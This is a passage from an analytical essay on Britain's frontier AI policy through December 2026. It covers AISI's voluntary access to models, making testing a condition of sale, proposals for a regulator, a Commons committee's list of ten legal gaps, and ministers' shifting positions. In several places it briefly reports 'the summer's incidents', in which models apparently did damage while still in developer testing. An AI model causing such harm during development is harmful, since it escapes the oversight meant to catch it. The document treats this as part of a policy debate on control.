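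A legal duty might still have helped a little. The White House had made a request, and a legal obligation in Britain would have given a company a better excuse to decline it than a friendly understanding did. That excuse would have stopped working as soon as Washington turned its request into an order. American officials could also well have resented a British claim on American models and made their order sooner.

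The episode partly vindicates Meta's 2024 argument that an American company should answer to American rules. Sunak's plan worked best when the US government was content for Britain to test American models, and British law could not guarantee that.

### Making access a condition of sale

Parliament has more influence over companies that want British customers. A drug company with no British factory still has to show the MHRA its trial results, because it cannot normally sell a medicine in Britain without a licence. Parliament could similarly forbid companies to offer a frontier model to British customers until AISI had had access to it for, say, three weeks.

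British law already reaches foreign companies in this way. The Online Safety Act covers foreign websites with many British users, and data protection law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain. These laws are hard to enforce abroad. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan, which says it has no presence in Britain, refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, £7.5 million in 2022, and three years later the two were still disputing before tribunals whether British law applied.

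British law would be easier to enforce against frontier developers than against 4chan, because they have London offices, British business customers and contracts they could lose. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could regulate some of its work directly, before any sale.

A condition of sale would apply to every company selling in Britain, whatever its relations with AISI. It would also weaken the commercial pressure that makes voluntary testing unreliable, since a company that gave AISI three weeks to test a model would know that its rivals had to do the same. The condition need not delay a British release, because a company that handed over its model three weeks before launch could release it in Britain on the same day as everywhere else.

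But the condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling in Britain, or to the summer's incidents, all of which, Narayan noted, arose in testing or development environments before any sale. It would do little about models whose weights are free to download, because British users could get them from foreign sites. A model that helps criminals break into a British hospital's network is just as dangerous if they use it from abroad.

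The main drawback of legal powers is that a company might delay releasing a model in Britain, or not release it there at all. Elle Smith's opinion piece for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that compared releases in Europe with those in the United States. According to the piece, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

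She uses the figures to warn against regulation, but they also support a milder conclusion. Britain had no frontier AI law and still missed or waited for 7% of releases. The EU, with the AI Act and several other strict technology laws, did only four percentage points worse, and part of that gap may have nothing to do with the AI Act. But the percentages count all models equally, and a country that waited three months for the best one could lose more than they suggest. Elle Smith gives the example of a flaw that someone had just found, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, a programming language that runs most websites. British companies without such tools would be slower to find their own flaws, while attackers abroad might already have the tools.

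Constantin reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said on the BBC on 6 December 2026 that a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive and that no country could pass such a law on its own. He thought that writing rules with no companies left to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argued that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

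Britain could lose AISI's early access to a model, British customers' ability to buy it, or both. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. If Britain made that access a condition of sale, companies could respond by withholding the model from both AISI and British customers. Few companies would abandon the British market to avoid sending a notice or lending AISI a model for three weeks, but more might if AISI could then forbid the release.

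### Proposals for a British law

Ritchie and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2025, proposed a flexible, "principles-based" regulator for the most advanced AI development. The Sunak government's white paper also set out principles, but they were not legally binding. Under the 2025 proposal, the law would impose broad duties on companies, such as a duty to assess and reduce severe risks, and a regulator would judge whether each company's methods were good enough. The FCA already supervises financial companies partly in this way.

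The proposal addresses Sunak's worry that detailed rules would go out of date, since a regulator could expect better tests as science improved, without a new Act. But it gives the regulator so much discretion that a company could not always know in advance what would satisfy it. The regulator would also need experts, and most of the government's experts on frontier models work at AISI. If AISI became the regulator, it would lose the non-regulatory status that Sunak thought had won the companies' trust. If it stayed separate, the regulator would have to hire its own experts or rely on AISI's findings, in which case companies might still become more guarded with AISI.

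The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, wanted a narrower bill that dealt only with frontier AI. Such a bill would apply to perhaps a dozen companies, and Parliament could pass it without first settling arguments about copyright, employment or police use of facial recognition. But it would not change the position of Ms Smith, the invented job applicant in the government's 2024 example. The Joint Committee on Human Rights considered people in her position in September 2026 and argued that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm, which will often be the developer.

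The fullest list of missing powers is in *Guardrails for growth*, which Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The committee has a Labour majority, so Labour ministers, like Sunak's, faced this criticism from their own side. The committee called AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but said voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or action when AISI and a company disagreed about safety. It found ten gaps, most of which match one of the five powers.

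| Gap | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | All five powers, and above all stopping a release |
| Statutory powers for model access | Access |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Safety evidence, with access to check it |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Models that nobody outside the company can use yet |
| Safety evidence before release | Safety evidence |
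| Mandatory incident reporting | Incident reports |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Stopping a release |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Stopping a release, especially of open weights |
| Liability and redress | People's ability to claim after harm |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees' ability to report what a company conceals |

In 2023, ministers talked mainly about testing models before release. The most important addition to that debate is the gap in legal powers over how companies train models and use them internally. The summer's incidents showed that a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. This gap is also the hardest for Britain to close. The committee noted that mostly American and Chinese companies develop the most advanced models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", and Britain cannot inspect data centres in the United States.

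The committee did not think a law would be enough, and suggested that Britain might need five approaches together: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It opened a call for evidence on how Britain could secure such a convention in 2027, when the country holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. A convention is the best available answer to the interruption of September 2026, because it could protect AISI's access where a British Act could not, but only if the United States signed it.

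More than 70 MPs and peers wanted to go much further. They asked Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

### Where ministers stood by December 2026

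Parliament has passed no law devoted to frontier AI since Sunak left office in July 2024. Labour had promised one, but in January 2026 a speaker in the Lords complained that ministers had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Labour's ministers have also kept much of Sunak's reasoning. In April 2026 Narayan told an MP that the "vast majority" of AI systems should face regulation at the point of use (Parallel Parliament). In his September statement he committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to help the government respond when AI agents cause incidents. He also promised to consider whether official cyber-security codes and guidance should cover autonomous AI more fully. None of these measures would have given AISI a right to see a model. On 23 September, the day before Politico's story about the White House, Narayan (2026) assured Byrne in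 a letter that the government was still considering "the full range of potential interventions".

On 12 October the government announced further measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that they included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. A week later ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the computer networks of essential services such as health, energy and transport. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose modestly, as helping the government to understand AI cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring. Consultation and detailed regulations were to follow.

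Elle Smith describes what appears to be the same clause in much stronger terms. She says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. If an energy company used a model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. Smith opposes the clause and had reason to stress its reach, which in practice would depend on the regulations. Like the white paper, the clause starts from the use of AI in a British industry, but it also follows the supply chain back to developers, whom the white paper never reached. It would cover cyber risks to essential services but not risks such as a model's ability to provide information about biological weapons. A month after ministers tabled the amendment, Byrne's committee still wrote that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI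 safety.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. In late November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that nations must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for pre-release testing to become the norm, and within days Reynolds ruled out making it a legal duty.

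By then the government had decided to seek common international safeguards through the G20 before introducing a dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A week after Bletchley, Sunak's ministers had told Parliament the reverse, that international agreements needed a robust domestic framework to support them.
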